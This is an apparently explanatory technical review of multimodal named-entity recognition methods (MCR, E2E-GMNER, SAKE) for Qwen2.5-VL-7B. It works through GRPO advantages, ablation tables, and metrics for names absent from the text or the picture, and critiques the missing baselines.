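Suppose there are only four answers, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the last answer less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps the training stable. GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, so it does not need a second model to predict how good an answer should be.

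If all eight answers get the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from them. This is one reason to teach several styles of reasoning in the first stage, since a model with only one style tends to produce very similar answers. Ma and colleagues also discarded training samples whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.1.

### What each part contributes

The table shows F1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when Ma and colleagues left out one part of MCR at a time:

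| Version | Names and types | Names and locations | Complete triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MCR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 70.6 |
| No first stage | 66.2 | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| More fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 81.7 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| One reasoning style | 81.1 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| No checks or warnings in the instructions | 80.9 | 70.1 | 66.7 |

Reinforcement learning without the first stage did far worse than plain fine-tuning, which scored 82.2 on names and types. Adding reinforcement learning to the first stage raised the score on complete triples by about two points. Ma and colleagues give no N-Rates for these versions, so the table does not show which part of MCR removes absent names.

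The scores on MNER-MI, the dataset of posts with several pictures, do include plain fine-tuning:

| Model | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 84.0 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| | MCR | 84.1 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| MimoVL-7B | Plain fine-tuning | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| | MCR | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.8 |

Ma and colleagues take the gains as a sign that MCR reduces the effect of irrelevant pictures. Fewer image-only entities should raise precision, but Qwen's precision hardly changed. Its F1 rose because it found more of the gold entities. MimoVL's precision rose by 2.9 points and its recall by 4.2, so fewer image-only entities could explain part of its gain.

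### The missing comparison

Ma and colleagues publish no N-Rate for plain fine-tuning, which is the main weakness in the case for MCR. Any training on gold answers might have had the same effect, because all the names in those answers come from the sentence.

The precision scores suggest that probably fewer than 5% of the names Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave after plain fine-tuning were absent from the sentence. Its precision on names and types was 83.0% after plain fine-tuning and 82.6% after MCR. If 5% of the names after plain fine-tuning had been absent from the sentence, other errors would have made up only 12% of its output, compared with 17.3% after MCR. There is no obvious reason why plain fine-tuning would be so much better than MCR at avoiding all other kinds of error.

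Studies of text alone suggest the same. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model reported no names absent from the text, but it had to copy out the sentence. Their fine-tuned models did almost as well on English news when they listed entities by type instead, with an average F1 of 92.6 compared with 93.6. In *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations*, fine-tuning improved LLaMA-2 7B's performance by 47.78% on court passages that did not contain the requested entities.

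None of this measures what happens with pictures. A direct test would run the text check on the plainly fine-tuned models' answers. Ma and colleagues must already have produced those answers to calculate the other scores. Without that result, one can credit the low N-Rates to training on the task, but not to MCR specifically.

MCR has a clearer advantage in grounding. On complete triples, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 from 62.7 with plain fine-tuning to 70.6, and MimoVL-7B's from 62.0 to 69.6. Qwen's score on names and types rose by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of its gain came from the locations.

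Part of this gain may come from extra data. Ma and colleagues describe the plain baseline as fine-tuned on GMNER data, while MCR also used MNER-MI and 14,000 samples from GREC, a dataset for finding the part of a picture that matches a description.

The baseline may also have been weak. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SAKE*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the same task and reached 68.5 on complete triples, which would reduce MCR's advantage to about two points. They appear to have trained all the model's parameters, while Ma and colleagues trained a small set of added ones. Tang, Yu and colleagues also accept a match with any of an entity's gold boxes, and some entities have more than one. On names and types, the two baselines are almost identical, at 82.3 and 82.2.

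### Entities that the picture does not show

The grounding gain includes fewer cases of textual bias, such as the box around Kevin Durant for Iggy. Ma and colleagues measure this with three figures for entities whose location is None:

N-Pre = correct None entries / all None entries that the model reported

N-Rec = correct None entries / all None entries in the gold answers

N-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

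An entry is correct if its name matches a gold name and both have the location None, regardless of type. Suppose ten gold entities are not in the pictures, and the model gives the location None to eight names, of which seven are correct. Then N-Pre is 7/8 = 87.5%, N-Rec is 7/10 = 70%, and N-F1 is about 77.8%.

If the model draws a box for Iggy, N-Rec falls because one correct None entry is missing. N-Pre does not fall, because it covers only the entries that the model marked as None. For the same reason, an image-only entity with a box does not affect N-Pre, so these figures would not include Manchester United if the model drew a box around the club's badge.

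For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all three figures were nearly 14 points higher with MCR than with plain fine-tuning. The two versions were about equally good at names and types, so most of the difference must come from better decisions about what the picture shows. This comparison includes the right baseline, unlike the N-Rate results, but the extra training data may again have contributed.

Results on GREC are less consistent. Some of its descriptions match nothing in the picture, so the right answer is to give no box. Compared with plain fine-tuning, MCR raised Qwen's accuracy on these descriptions from 70.6% to 74.7% on one test set but lowered it from 70.2% to 69.7% on the other. It raised MimoVL's accuracy on both, from 65.7% to 75.7% and from 69.6% to 71.9%.

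### E2E-GMNER and SAKE

Two other systems from April 2026 also start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of them, *E2E-GMNER* by Zhang and colleagues, addresses misleading pictures by training the model to write two short analyses before its answer. One is about whether the picture contains useful clues, and the other is about relevant background knowledge. A larger model wrote the analyses for the training data.

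Removing this reasoning lowered F1 on complete triples only slightly, from 63.9 to 62.6. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the training analyses instead of the 72-billion-parameter one, F1 was 61.2, lower than with no analyses, so poor reasoning in the training data can do harm.

Zhang and colleagues also shifted and resized the gold boxes slightly at random during training, so that the model would not depend on exact coordinates. Removing this step lowered the score to 61.5. They describe it as the less important of the two components, but it mattered more in their results. On names and types, E2E-GMNER scored 77.7, about the same as a text-only BERT tagger. Zhang and colleagues do not give this score for the version without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the analyses helped with names.

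SAKE deals with names that the model does not know. One of MCR's failures was "Ay Ziggy Zoomba", a name the model had no prior knowledge of. SAKE's prompt uses the same name as an example of one that might refer to a song, a person or a place. SAKE can search the web for text to find out what a name refers to, and for images to find out what it looks like.

The difficulty is getting the model to search when it should. Tang and colleagues prompted the untrained Qwen model to report how certain it was about entities, and it mostly reported high certainty. Yet 63.5% of its results were wrong answers given without a search. When they trained it with reinforcement learning alone, it stopped searching.

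They therefore tested what the model knew, instead of asking it, by having it answer each training post four times and checking how often it got each entity right. Entities it never got right became examples of when to search, and entities it got right all four times became examples of when not to. They used the cases in between for reinforcement learning, which rewarded a high F1 and applied a small penalty for searches once F1 was good enough. The final system scored 87.0 on names and types and 75.6 on complete triples.

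After a text search, SAKE prompts the model to discard "noise", such as common words and fragments, and to correct names with the wrong boundaries. This could remove "squad" from the list for the Van Gaal post. It would probably not remove Manchester United, because a search would confirm that the club exists. SAKE prompts the model for entities from the text but does not explicitly ban those found only in the image.

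A model's certainty is not a good substitute for the text check either. The model may be certain, and right, that a badge in the image is Manchester United's, but the club still should not be listed if the text doesn't mention it.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report how many predicted names were absent from the sentence, but their F1 scores set loose upper limits. SAKE's F1 of 87.0 requires a precision of at least 76.9%, even with perfect recall, so its N-Rate can be at most 23.1%. The same calculation gives a limit of 36.5% for E2E-GMNER. The real rates are probably far lower, since both systems were trained on gold answers.
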